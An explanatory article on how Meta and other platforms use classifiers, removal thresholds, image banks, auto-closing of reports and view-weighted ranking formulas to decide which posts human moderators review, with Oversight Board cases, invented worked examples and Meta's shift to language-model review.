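# How Automated Queues and Ranking Decide What Content Moderators Review

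## How a post reaches a human reviewer, or does not

Content moderation means checking what people publish on an online service against its rules, and removing or restricting what breaks them. Large platforms have too many posts for people to read them all, so software screens posts first and handles most of them without human review. Human reviewers judge the posts that the software sends them, which are a small and far from random share of the total.

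Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best documented case. Users of the two services publish billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023). *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Meta's ranking system, reports that around 15,000 people reviewed over 2 million items a day in December 2021. That is more than 130 items per reviewer each day, but only roughly one post in a thousand, or fewer. Much of this work has since been moving to AI. Language models have already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited by heise in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

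### How a post comes to notice

The oldest signal is the user report, which someone files when they think a post breaks the rules. *How We Review Content* (2020), by Facebook directors King and Gotimer, says the company's moderation began this way, with staff looking at individual posts that users had reported. In *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024), Meta explains that when reviewers spent most of their time on reports, they often spent too much of it on posts that were mild or clearly within the rules.

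Reports also do not correspond one to one with posts. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook researchers on simulating the company's review system, calls each reviewing task a "job". Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. A report against a whole page can create separate jobs for the posts on it.

Software can flag a post before any user reports it. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule. Meta runs many of them, for nudity, hate speech and so on, so each post gets several scores. Some classifiers learn from reviewers' past decisions, while others are hand-written patterns that pick out particular phrases. Avadhanula and colleagues describe one that engineers built quickly after the 2021 European football championship final, when users sent racist abuse to Black players using emojis that are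 harmless in other settings. Retraining the existing models would have been slow, so Meta launched a classifier that looked for those emojis together with talk of football, and combined this with an estimate of the post's sentiment.

Other posts are detected because they are copies of something that reviewers have already judged. The usual tool is a hash, a fingerprint that an algorithm computes from a file. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which also identify images that look very similar. Perceptual hashes compare how images look rather than what they show, so they can match similar-looking photographs of different objects and may not match very different photographs of the same object.

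At Meta, reviewers pick out images for a store called a bank, and software compares posts with it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the body that hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, sets out the options. The company can program a bank to delete matching posts, to cover them with a warning screen, or to ignore them because the banked image is harmless. It can check images at the moment of upload, or search through posts that are already up. The cartoon in that case had been on Facebook for 16 months, with three views and no user reports, when a match brought it down. (Meta later accepted that the cartoon broke no rule.)

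Near-copies are harder for software to match than exact copies. Meta (2022) gives the example of a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a third version in which two small wording changes make the headline true. People can easily tell which of these are the same post, but software will remove the accurate version if it matches too loosely and miss the screenshot if it matches too strictly.

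For most types of violation, more than 90% of the content Meta acts on was found by its software before anyone reported it. The figure excludes violations that neither software nor users noticed, so it could be high even on a platform that misses many of them.

### What the software decides

Once a post has a score, a report or a match, the software decides whether to act on it, whether to send it to human review, and where to place it in the review queue.

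Predicting a violation and acting on it are separate steps. At Meta, one model estimates whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and another system then determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it less prominently) or send it to human reviewers. The link between the steps is a threshold, the score above or below which the system acts without human review. King and Gotimer describe the upper end of the scale, where the software rates a violation as nearly certain and may remove the post automatically. Less certain cases go into a queue for reviewers, and posts with low scores stay up.

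Setting the removal threshold involves a trade-off between precision, the share of removed items that really broke the rules, and recall, the share of all rule-breaking items that the system caught. Lowering the threshold raises recall because the software catches more violations, but it usually lowers precision because more innocent posts are removed too. The right setting depends on the type of harm and on what happens to mistakes afterwards. In a draft of its code of practice on illegal content, Ofcom asks certain services that scan for known images of child sexual abuse to strike "an appropriate balance" between precision and recall, considering factors such as how common the material is on the service and how well the service identifies false alarms. These services should also keep a written record of how they struck the balance, and review it at least every six months.

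Software can decide to leave a post alone in response to a user's complaint as well as a score. According to Meta, when a user reports a post that its software can analyse, the software may or may not take action, and a person does not necessarily look at the post. Auto-closing is when software ends a user report or an appeal without a person having looked at it, after which the report counts as dealt with.

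Admission is the decision whether an item enters the review queue, and it can depend on more than a score. In one case study, Makhijani and colleagues simulated a system that admitted posts based on the type of content, the number of views since posting, and whether the classifier's score was below a threshold. A program checked the posts periodically and added those that met the criteria, so a post that did not qualify at first could qualify later because more people had seen it.

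Ofcom's draft code has a different kind of rule for sending posts to review when they may contain intimate images shared without consent. Some hashes in the databases of these images are "unverified", meaning that nobody had confirmed the image was abusive when its hash was added. The first time a post matches an unverified hash, the service should treat the match as a reason for suspicion and review the post. It may take down later matches without review if it has enough confidence in its matching. The first review need not involve a person, since Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) leaves room for a service to use other technology to determine whether the image is intimate.

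Admitted items go into a review queue, where they wait for a human reviewer. Platforms usually split the queue by language and suspected violation, so one queue might hold suspected hate speech from a single country. Meta says its reviewers cover more than 80 languages, and each works only on queues that fit their skills. A reviewer can clear an item, pass it to a colleague or enforce the rule, for instance by removing the post. Hard cases can go up to subject or policy specialists, as Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes.

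An item's ranking score is the number that sets its place in the queue. Facebook's reviewers once took reports in the order they arrived. Meta now ranks items by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading, and their severity, which is the weight a platform assigns to the harm done by a type of violation. Ofcom's draft code names much the same considerations for large services and for services with several kinds of risk: how many British users would come across the item, how badly it could harm them, and how likely it is to be illegal. This shows that a regulator finds Meta's factors sensible, but not that other platforms rank items the same way.

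In the system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe, the queue has no fixed end, so the order of review matters more. Each time a reviewer becomes free, the software chooses from all the items currently available, and that set keeps changing as new posts arrive and older ones gain views. An item near the bottom may move up later if it starts to spread, or it may stay there for good, in which case being admitted to the queue made no difference. Such items, together with those the software never flagged, form the unreviewed pool, which is everything left up without human review.

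### One day on an invented platform

In an invented example, users of a platform publish 1,000,000 posts in a day, and 10,000 of these break the rules. Software removes 4,000 posts, flags 20,000 more for people to check, and leaves the remaining 976,000 alone. The reviewers have time for 10,000 of the flagged posts and take them in ranked order. In this example reviewers are always right, although real reviewers make mistakes.

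| What happens to the posts | Posts | Violations | Posts within the rules | Does a person look? | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Software removes them | 4,000 | 3,800 | 200 | No | All come down |
| Software flags them and reviewers reach them | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | Yes | The 3,000 violations come down |
| Software flags them but reviewers do not reach them | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | No | All stay up |
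| Software leaves them alone | 976,000 | 2,200 | 973,800 | No | All stay up |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **10,000** | **990,000** | **10,000 posts seen** | **7,000 come down** |

Human reviewers saw 1% of the posts. The 986,000 posts they did not review included 3,200 violations that stayed up. The software had flagged 1,000 of these, but no reviewer reached them in time. Hiring more reviewers would address those 1,000 but not the other 2,200, which never entered the queue. To find these, the platform would need a better classifier, a lower threshold for adding posts to the queue, or user reports.

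Nobody reviewed the 4,000 automatic removals either. The unreviewed pool excludes them because they did not stay up, but 200 of them were mistakes. Those mistakes are likely to stand unless the people who wrote the posts appeal and a person, rather than a program, handles the appeal.

Software and reviewers together took down 7,000 posts, of which 6,800 were violations, so precision is about 97%. Recall is 68%, because they took down 6,800 of the 10,000 violations. Precision doesn't count the 3,200 violations that stayed up, so someone who saw only that figure would think the platform had very little left to fix.

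In this example, reviewers found 3,000 violations by checking 10,000 of the 20,000 flagged posts in ranked order. Had they picked the 10,000 at random, they could have expected to find about 2,000. Because the ranking puts likely violations first, the reviewed posts are not representative of the rest. Three in ten of the reviewed posts broke the rules, compared with one in ten of the flagged posts that reviewers did not reach and roughly one in 440 of the posts that the software left alone.

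Prevalence is the share of content, or of content views, that breaks the rules, estimated from a sample. In the example, prevalence by number of posts is 1% before moderation and about 0.3% among the posts still up afterwards. Prevalence by views could be very different, since one violation that spreads widely may get more views than thousands that hardly anyone opens. Facebook's published figure for hate speech is based on views and was 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020, as Makhijani and colleagues report.

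The staff of a real platform would not have this table, because they would have human verdicts on only 10,000 posts. For the other 990,000, they would have only scores, reports and matches. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a platform knows the correct answers only for the items its system selected for review. Avadhanula and colleagues faced it at Meta, where engineers learn how severe a violation is only after a reviewer has examined the post. Their system therefore sends some posts to reviewers partly to learn from the verdicts, which uses reviewing time that could have gone to posts more likely to be violations.

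## What software settles without a person

Moderation software settles most cases before a human reviewer sees them. It can remove a post, leave it alone, treat it as a copy of something already judged, merge a new report with an older one, or close a report that has waited too long. All of these save reviewing time, and a platform with billions of posts cannot do without them, but it is hard to choose which mistakes to accept in return.

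Much of what outsiders know about those mistakes comes from the Oversight Board. It picks a few cases from the appeals that users send it, so its rulings show how mistakes happen at Meta but not how often.

### Setting the thresholds

Suppose the software on the previous section's invented platform removed the 4,000 posts that scored 0.95 or more. Reviewers still have time for 10,000 posts a day, and they start with the highest scores. The table shows the same day with three different removal thresholds.

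| Removal threshold | Posts software removes | Wrongful removals | Posts in the queue | Queued posts nobody reaches | Violations left up |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 20 | 22,000 | 12,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| 0.80 | 7,000 | 1,400 | 17,000 | 7,000 | 2,900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 means that software removes another 3,000 posts, of which 1,800 break the rules and 1,200 do not. But the number of violations left up falls by only 300, because reviewers would have reached all 3,000 posts anyway, taken down the 1,800 and left the other 1,200 up. They now spend that time on 3,000 posts further down the queue, where one in ten breaks the rules. The 1,800 violations also come down sooner, which matters if they are spreading fast.

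Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 is a much better trade-off, because it also catches 300 more violations but causes 180 wrongful removals instead of 1,200.

If this platform had enough reviewers to clear the whole queue, 2,200 violations would still stay up at any of the three settings because they never enter the queue. Lowering the removal threshold would then only remove violations faster and cause more wrongful removals. The case for lowering it therefore depends heavily on how short of reviewers the platform is.

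Software does nothing with posts that score below a lower threshold. Suppose the platform reduces this threshold and adds another 30,000 posts to the review queue, 600 of them violations. Reviewers are already busy with higher-scoring posts, so they find none of the 600 unless the platform hires more people or the ranking moves some of those posts up for another reason, such as a large audience. The platform could also raise the threshold and drop the 10,000 posts that reviewers never reach. The same violations would stay up, but the platform could say that its reviewers clear the queue every day.

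A platform can show a post to fewer people instead of removing it or taking no action. Facebook did this when its software was not certain enough to delete a post, and it did not punish the accounts responsible, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of an October 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation.

In October 2023, Meta lowered the score thresholds at which its software removed posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. Users were posting far more violent and graphic material than usual after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), the change covered the rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. It made Meta less likely to miss violations where it was short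 of reviewers, but more likely to remove posts that broke no rule.

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of an attack at or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa hospital, with people, including children, lying injured or lifeless on the ground. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta's software removed the video under the rules on graphic violence, and no person reviewed it then or on appeal. Software also rejected the user's appeal, because Meta's classifiers gave "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

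After the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the video again. The relevant rule banned videos showing internal organs, and Meta could not establish that this one did. Meta said that even if the video did show them, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. Meta restored the video with the warning screen.

If software removes a post because its score is high and then rejects the appeal for the same reason, the appeal is hardly an independent check, since one error in the score decides both. The effect of the lower threshold is less certain. The Oversight Board says only that it "may have" made matters worse, and a video that scored high enough to lose an appeal automatically might well have been removed under the old setting too. The Board also found that Meta's software did not seem able to put a warning screen on graphic footage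 that a user had posted to condemn violence. It was unclear whether the software could send such footage to a person instead.

To limit the damage from mistakes in this conflict, Meta withheld the usual strike when software removed a video because it matched a banked one. Strikes can add up to restrictions on an account. The company meant the lower thresholds to be temporary, but it still had not raised them by 11 December 2023, more than two months after the attack.

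Moving a threshold affects every post of a given type, including those the classifier handles well. A platform can also send people a group of posts that its classifier tends to get wrong. Meta did this after its software removed an Instagram picture explaining the symptoms of breast cancer, part of an awareness campaign popular in Brazil. The picture included uncovered nipples, which Meta's rules generally prohibit but allow for medical and educational purposes. The nudity classifier did not factor in the words "breast cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the picture.

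The Oversight Board advised Meta to get better at detecting text laid over images. In July 2021, Meta introduced changes that help Instagram recognise text and other signs that a post is about breast cancer. The Board reports that in the 30 days from 26 February 2023, these changes helped to send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that software would previously have removed. That is about 83 posts a day, at a company whose reviewers handled over 2 million items a day in late 2021. The figure includes every post sent to reviewers, whether or not they kept it, so it does not show how many wrongful removals the changes prevented. It does suggest that sending people the posts that software is known to misjudge can add little to reviewers' workload.

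The fix depends on somebody noticing the weakness, which is easier when the software removes too much, because people whose posts disappear can complain, as the Instagram user did. When a classifier misreads a post and leaves it up, as happened with a Polish post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves, the author has no reason to object.

### Matching against banks of known images

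A classifier makes a new estimate for each post, while an image bank applies a decision that people have already made to every copy that turns up. Each decision, right or wrong, therefore affects many more posts.

The best documented example is a cartoon that resembled the crest of Colombia's national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. A Meta reviewer mistakenly submitted it to a bank of material linked to criminal organisations, and software began to remove copies. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so that safeguard evidently failed.

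Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers sided with them in 210 cases, or 98%. In the case that went to the Board, Meta upheld the removal but gave a different reason, saying that the cartoon broke the rules on violence and incitement. It later conceded that neither rule applied.

Reviewers had cleared the same picture 210 times while it remained in the bank. Meta's system for detecting banked images with many successful appeals did send an alert to an engineering team around the time of this removal. But when the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had rechecked the cartoon or removed it from the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for doing so.

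The true number of wrongful removals is higher than 215, because many people never appeal. Meta calculated the total but barred the Board from publishing it, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The company reversed the remaining removals and any penalties only after the Board took up the case.

Copies of a banked image are the same picture, so if an appeal shows that one removal was wrong, the others probably were too, except where the surrounding text changes the meaning. A successful appeal against a classifier's decision is weak evidence about the next post, which may be quite different. A platform could recheck a banked image after a handful of successful appeals and suspend automatic removal in the meantime.

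The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images that attract many successful appeals, limit how long a wrongly banked image stays in the bank after someone questions it, and publish error rates for each policy. At the time, Meta audited banks individually and had no overall measure of their accuracy, though it was working on one. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists the first recommendation as "implementing in part".

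Some banks are shared between companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, points out in its comment on the Colombian case (CDT, 2022) that Meta takes part in a shared database of hashes run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. CDT could not tell whether Meta kept that database separate from its own banks. An error in a shared database could lead several platforms to remove the same harmless image, and an appeal won on one of them would not necessarily correct the others.

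A bank also fails when an image that belongs in it is missing. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) compares two AI-made sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), one of an American public figure and one of an Indian public figure. After one user posted the American image, specialists ruled against it and Meta banked it, so software automatically removed the next copy, which a different user posted. The Indian image stayed on Instagram until the Board chose the case, and Meta banked it only when the Board asked why it had not done so.

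Meta said that news reports had alerted it to the spread of the American image and that there had been none about the Indian one. It also said that adding an image of this type to a bank generally needs approval from internal teams, since a bank can cause many wrongful removals. That caution might have prevented the removal of the Colombian cartoon, but it left people to report each copy of the Indian image. The Board worried most about private individuals, whose images the press is unlikely to mention.

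Even a well-run bank is of limited use against deepfakes. The Digital Rights Foundation, which commented on the case, observed that a bank can match only images that are already known, and that AI makes it easy to produce new ones.

### Merging duplicate reports

If 500 people report the same video and each report becomes a separate 30-second task, reviewers will spend more than four hours on one decision. A platform can avoid this by merging the reports, so a reviewer judges the video once and all 500 people get the answer. The Facebook system that Makhijani and colleagues describe kept reports made at different times as separate jobs.

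Merging reports is safest while they are all still waiting for review. Attaching a new report to a decision from months ago is riskier, because the earlier reviewer may have been wrong, the new report may give a different reason, or the rules may have changed.

In September 2020, an Instagram user posted a meme of Squidward, a cartoon character, with false claims about the Holocaust. Meta's rules did not explicitly prohibit Holocaust denial until five weeks later, so a decision made before then would have been a poor guide to a later report. A platform that merges reports over long periods therefore needs to reopen old decisions when a rule changes, and should probably treat a report with a new reason as a new case.

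One benefit of keeping reports separate is that a post gets several chances at a correct decision. Users reported the Squidward meme six times, but none of the reports led Meta to remove it.

### Closing reports and appeals unread

Software can automatically close reports that reviewers do not get to. In the Indian deepfake case, a user reported the image as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so software closed it. The user appealed, but software closed the appeal too, and the image stayed up.

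Meta told the Oversight Board that software may close a report if nobody has reviewed it within 48 hours and Meta's technology does not detect a high likelihood of a violation. The rule applies to every type of violation except child sexual abuse material.

The two conditions are related. A post's place in the queue depends partly on its estimated likelihood of being a violation, so a post that the classifier scores too low tends to wait longer. The same low score makes it eligible for closing after 48 hours. A user report that could have corrected the error may therefore go unread.

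The time limit keeps old reports, many of them about posts that are within the rules, from piling up indefinitely. But the same 48 hours applies to a rude comment and to a sexual deepfake, which can do most of its harm in that time. The Board considered whether sexual images shared without consent should be exempt from auto-closing, as child abuse material is. It decided that it knew too little about auto-closing across Meta's policies to make a recommendation, and called for careful assessment of the risks. It also noted that users may not know that an appeal can end without anyone reviewing it.

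In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many moderators from working, Facebook warned that some reports would get no human review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that three years later, users were still getting a message that cited a high volume of reports and said "we weren't able to review your report this time". Meta said it weighed how serious the threat was likely to be and how many people might see the post, but declined to say how many reports went without human review.

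The Axios reporter flagged a number of anti-transgender comments on their own post. Facebook left all of them up, some after finding no violation and others without a review. After the reporter contacted its press office, the company removed all but three. The removed comments included at least one that Facebook had previously said it could not review. This is one person's experience, and most users cannot take their reports to the press office, but it shows that a closed report is not evidence that the reported content was harmless.

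Something similar happened in Sudan with a video of a captive of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Facebook users reported the video shortly after it went up, but Meta did not prioritise their reports for human review, and it closed one user's appeal without a review. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024), a case-law database at Columbia University, Meta reviewed the video after the Board notified it of the case. Users in Sudan were then relying on Facebook for news of fighting and safe routes out.

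Automated systems handled four of the six reports about the Squidward meme. They either judged the post harmless or closed the report under what Meta called its COVID-19 automation policies. Meta had introduced these policies in 2020 as an emergency measure to reduce the number of reports that reached reviewers, while keeping potentially high-risk ones open. One person reported the meme in May 2023 and appealed when Meta left it up. Software closed the appeal under the same policies, more than three years after the pandemic began. The Oversight Board asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended them.

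Meta replied that it had. In its *Holocaust Denial Post*, last updated in March 2024, the company says it had since reconfigured the automation for other purposes, and that "COVID-19" remained only as an internal label that would have been technically difficult to change. It acknowledged that its earlier answers to the Board could have been clearer. Users whose appeals end this way now see a message that Meta's technology made a standard decision, instead of one about the pandemic.

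This explains the name, but it also means that closing appeals without human review had become a normal part of Meta's system. Human review would not have been enough on its own either, because reviewers saw the other two of the six reports and decided both times that the meme broke no rule.

### Facebook's limits on hate-speech reports

In 2019, before the pandemic, Facebook was already looking to save money by reviewing fewer reports, according to internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that October that Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints.

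Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) reports that Facebook adjusted an algorithm to ignore more user reports and added steps to the process of filing one. An author of one internal report thought the company "may have moved the needle too far" with the extra steps. A spokesman said that Facebook had since removed some of them. One document set a target of cutting the cost of reviewing hate speech by 15%.

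User reports were the place to cut because responding to them cost the most. Ars Technica puts the cost of human moderators in 2019 at $104 million, three-quarters of it for responding to reports. Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* describes an internal paper on hate speech from August 2019, in which 74.9% of spending went on reacting to problems and 25.1% on looking for them. The shares are almost the same, so the $104 million probably covers hate speech alone. Hate speech was Facebook's most expensive moderation problem because it needed reviewers all over the world who spoke the local language.

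The paper's unnamed author listed ways to spend less: reviewing fewer reports, fewer posts flagged by software and fewer appeals. The options included ignoring reports that seemed "benign" and making it harder to appeal. Facebook told Thalen that the paper did not call for budget cuts, that the company had made none, and that its teams spent more hours on hate speech every year. The last claim does not necessarily contradict the Journal's account, because total hours can rise while the hours spent on user reports fall.

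The changes also made Facebook's software look better. The company often cited the share of removed hate speech that its software had found before any user reported it. If software finds 900 violating posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 100, that share is 90%. If the platform then makes reporting harder and only 50 of those 100 reports arrive, the share rises to almost 95%, even though the software has found no more posts and 50 more violations stay up.

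In March 2021, a team of Facebook employees estimated that automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Facebook objected that such figures leave out other measures, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people, and said it judged itself by how much hate speech users saw. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports progress by that standard.

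### Language models in place of reviewers

Until recently, software mainly decided which posts people would judge, and removed the clearest violations itself. Meta now uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for some judgements it used to leave to reviewers. One early use was to shorten the queue. In a report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta said the models were taking posts out of review queues when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rule, according to TechRound. Meta also says the models perform better than people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

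In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside contractors for enforcement (Meta, 2026). These contractors employ many of the people who review posts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the contractors. Meta said the new systems could take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and work in areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods.

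The company published some early test results:

- The systems found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, which no review team had caught before.
- They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports about impersonation of the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
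- In a broader test, views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

These are large improvements, mostly in areas where offenders leave several clues. In one example, the AI detected that someone had logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer might find each step harmless on its own. The results are less informative about satire, political speech or reclaimed insults, where a decision depends on what the author meant.

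According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company first compares a model's answers with those of its most experienced reviewers, and lets the model make real decisions only when it has consistently done better than the existing system in all tests. People still write the rules, check the models' performance and handle the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as reports to the police and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can still appeal when Meta removes a single post, but Meta does not promise that a person will read the appeal.

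Language models had already taken over about half of Meta's review requests when the Financial Times reported on the company's plans in June 2026. Meta intended to raise this share to over 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives the target as 90% of review tasks in general. The headline applies the figure to staff, but the remaining tasks are likely to be the slow and difficult ones and may need far more than a tenth of the people.

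According to the Financial Times, Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead. The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, including, as heise notes, decisions on appeals, so they may have picked up reviewers' good and bad habits. Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work but has since told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so test results for Gemini may not hold for Muse Spark.

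Some of the company's employees think the change is going badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what several of them told the Guardian in November 2026. They said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts that should stay up. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

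Meta rejected the description. It said that in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that people can appeal.

Both accounts could be true, because accuracy can improve overall while it falls in one language. Suppose a test has 900 posts in English and 100 in other languages. Human reviewers make 90 mistakes on the English posts and 10 on the others, or 100 in all. The AI makes 70 and 17, or 87 in all. That is 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 70% more in the other languages. To settle the dispute, Meta would have to publish its results by language and by rule, with the number of mistakes as well as the percentage change.

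## How the queue is ranked, and whose content waits

The review queue usually holds more posts than reviewers can get through, so a post ranked near the bottom may never get a human decision.

### From order of arrival to ranking

Facebook first used AI to set the order of human review in 2020, according to Fortune (2020). VentureBeat reported that Facebook pooled user reports with posts its classifiers had flagged, then used software to filter and rank the pool instead of taking reports as they arrived.

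The ranking combines severity, virality and likelihood of violation. Meta counts both online and offline harm towards severity, and in practice suspected suicide, terrorism and child exploitation go ahead of spam. Ryan Barnes, a Facebook product manager, said the aim was to reach "the worst of the worst", NDTV reported.

On the invented platform from the earlier sections, reviewers find 3,000 violations in 10,000 reviews if they take flagged posts in ranked order. They would find about 2,000 if they picked flagged posts at random, and only about 100 if they picked at random from all 1,000,000 posts. Most of the improvement therefore comes from flagging, but ranking helps the same number of reviewers find about 1,000 more violations.

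Ranking also directs reviewers to violations that more people would otherwise see. Facebook's then chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Fortune that the purpose was to limit prevalence, which the company measures by views. Measuring by views gives the company little reason to review posts with small audiences, because removing them hardly changes the figure. When Axios asked in 2023 about reports that nobody reviewed, Meta stressed that the prevalence of rule-breaking content was extremely low. Prevalence can be that low across the whole platform even when a small group of users sees a lot of abuse.

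Facebook said openly which reports would wait. King and Gotimer wrote in 2020 that reviewers would be "less likely to review lower severity reports" about posts that few people were seeing or sharing. The time saved would go partly to appeals and to checking the software. Facebook also admitted that much of the content in a Wall Street Journal article about its failures to enforce its rules would have had low priority because it was less likely to go viral.

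### Meta's formula

Meta's researchers published the general form of the ranking in 2022. Avadhanula and colleagues give each post an "integrity value", which measures how much a platform gains by taking it down:

value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The formula counts only future views because a reviewer cannot undo the views a post has already had. Software predicts future views from the past audiences of similar posts by similar users, using a statistical model in which each burst of attention makes further attention more likely. The prediction also depends on privacy settings, according to VentureBeat, since a post that only friends can see has a limited audience.

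The system adds the constant to every post's predicted views. Without it, a post that nobody is likely to see would have a value close to zero, however serious the violation. Meta tunes the constant so that severe violations with small audiences still get enough priority.

Severity is zero for posts that break no rule. Only a review can establish a post's true severity, so the software has to predict it, taking into account how likely the post is to break a rule. If a post has a 50% chance of being a violation with a severity of 10 and a 50% chance of breaking no rule, its expected severity is 5.

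The system predicts severity by combining scores from many classifiers, but these scores are not directly comparable. A score of 0.9 may mean a near-certain violation from one classifier and very little from another. So the system splits each classifier's scores into bands and learns a multiplier for each band from recent reviews. Each multiplier is the slope of the best-fit line for predicting the severity reviewers found from the classifier's score.

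Suppose a nudity classifier gives a post 0.9 and a threat classifier gives it 0.4. If their multipliers are 2 and 10, the rescaled scores are 1.8 and 4, and the system uses the higher score, 4, as the post's predicted severity. It updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight, so a classifier that starts making mistakes soon has less influence. It also raises the scores of classifiers it is uncertain about, which sends some posts to reviewers partly to train the model.

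Ranking each post by its highest classifier score makes the order easy to explain, because staff can see which classifier put a post near the top. But this method doesn't combine weak signals, so a post with a slightly raised score from five classifiers ranks no higher than a post with the same score from only one.

### Four posts and two review slots

Suppose four posts are waiting and reviewers have time for two. Post A is a mild violation in a popular video, B is a threat in a small group, C is an insult in a busy discussion, and D is probably harmless. The numbers are invented, and the constant is 1,000.

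| Post | Predicted future views | Predicted severity | Value with a constant of 1,000 | Value with a constant of 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100,000 | 1 | 101,000 (first) | 100,000 (first) |
| B | 50 | 20 | 21,000 (second) | 1,000 (last) |
| C | 2,000 | 5 | 15,000 (third) | 10,000 (second) |
| D | 30,000 | 0.3 | 9,300 (last) | 9,000 (third) |

Reviewers see A and B with the constant, but without it B falls from second place to last and C is reviewed instead. The threat gets a review only if the constant is above 600, and it overtakes the popular video only above about 5,200.

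The severity weights matter just as much. If the platform gave threats a weight of 14 instead of 20, B's value would be 14,700 and C would go first. The same would happen if the weight stayed at 20 but the software put the chance of a real threat at 70%.

These weights are value judgements. A severity of 20 for B and 1 for A means that the platform considers one view of the threat as bad as 20 views of the mild violation. Data can help show how often threats lead to violence, but the platform still has to decide how many people's annoyance outweighs one person's fear.

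View counts measure some harms better than others. A scam that reaches twice as many people will probably cheat about twice as many, but a threat may do most of its harm when its target reads it. The constant partly corrects for this, but it is the same for every post, so a platform that wanted to treat threats and scams differently would have to adjust the severity weights or use a separate formula.

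### Which posts can wait

A post with a high value is not always the most urgent. Suppose one post will get 100,000 views spread evenly over ten days, and an equally severe one will get 20,000 spread evenly over the next five hours. Delaying review of the first by an hour lets it get about 400 more views, while the same delay lets the second get 4,000 more. Reviewers should start with the second, even though it will get fewer views in total.

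For this reason, Avadhanula and colleagues rank posts by how fast their value is changing. They adapted the rule from job-scheduling research, where rules of this kind are optimal under certain conditions. Makhijani and colleagues point out that Facebook's queues do not meet those conditions, because posts arrive unevenly, there are too few reviewers, and nobody knows a post's severity in advance.

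This rule also conflicts with the constant. Because the constant does not change over time, it has no effect if the system ranks posts strictly by the rate of change, and the threat in the small group goes back to the bottom of the queue. Avadhanula and colleagues do not explain how they deal with this. A platform could solve it by adding a constant to each post's hourly views, so that a delay counts as more harmful even for a post with almost no audience.

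*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of ranking a queue. LinkedIn ranks posts by the probability of a violation alone. Meta multiplies that probability by the post's views in the latest period. A third rule, which Facebook's simulation researchers considered, multiplies the probability by all the views the post is likely to get in future.

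Ranking posts only by the probability that they are harmful ignores the size of their audience. Ranking only by recent views misses posts that are about to spread. Ranking by predicted future views can put a probably harmless post near the top because it has a small chance of reaching an enormous audience. None of the three rules accounts for what the platform could learn by waiting.

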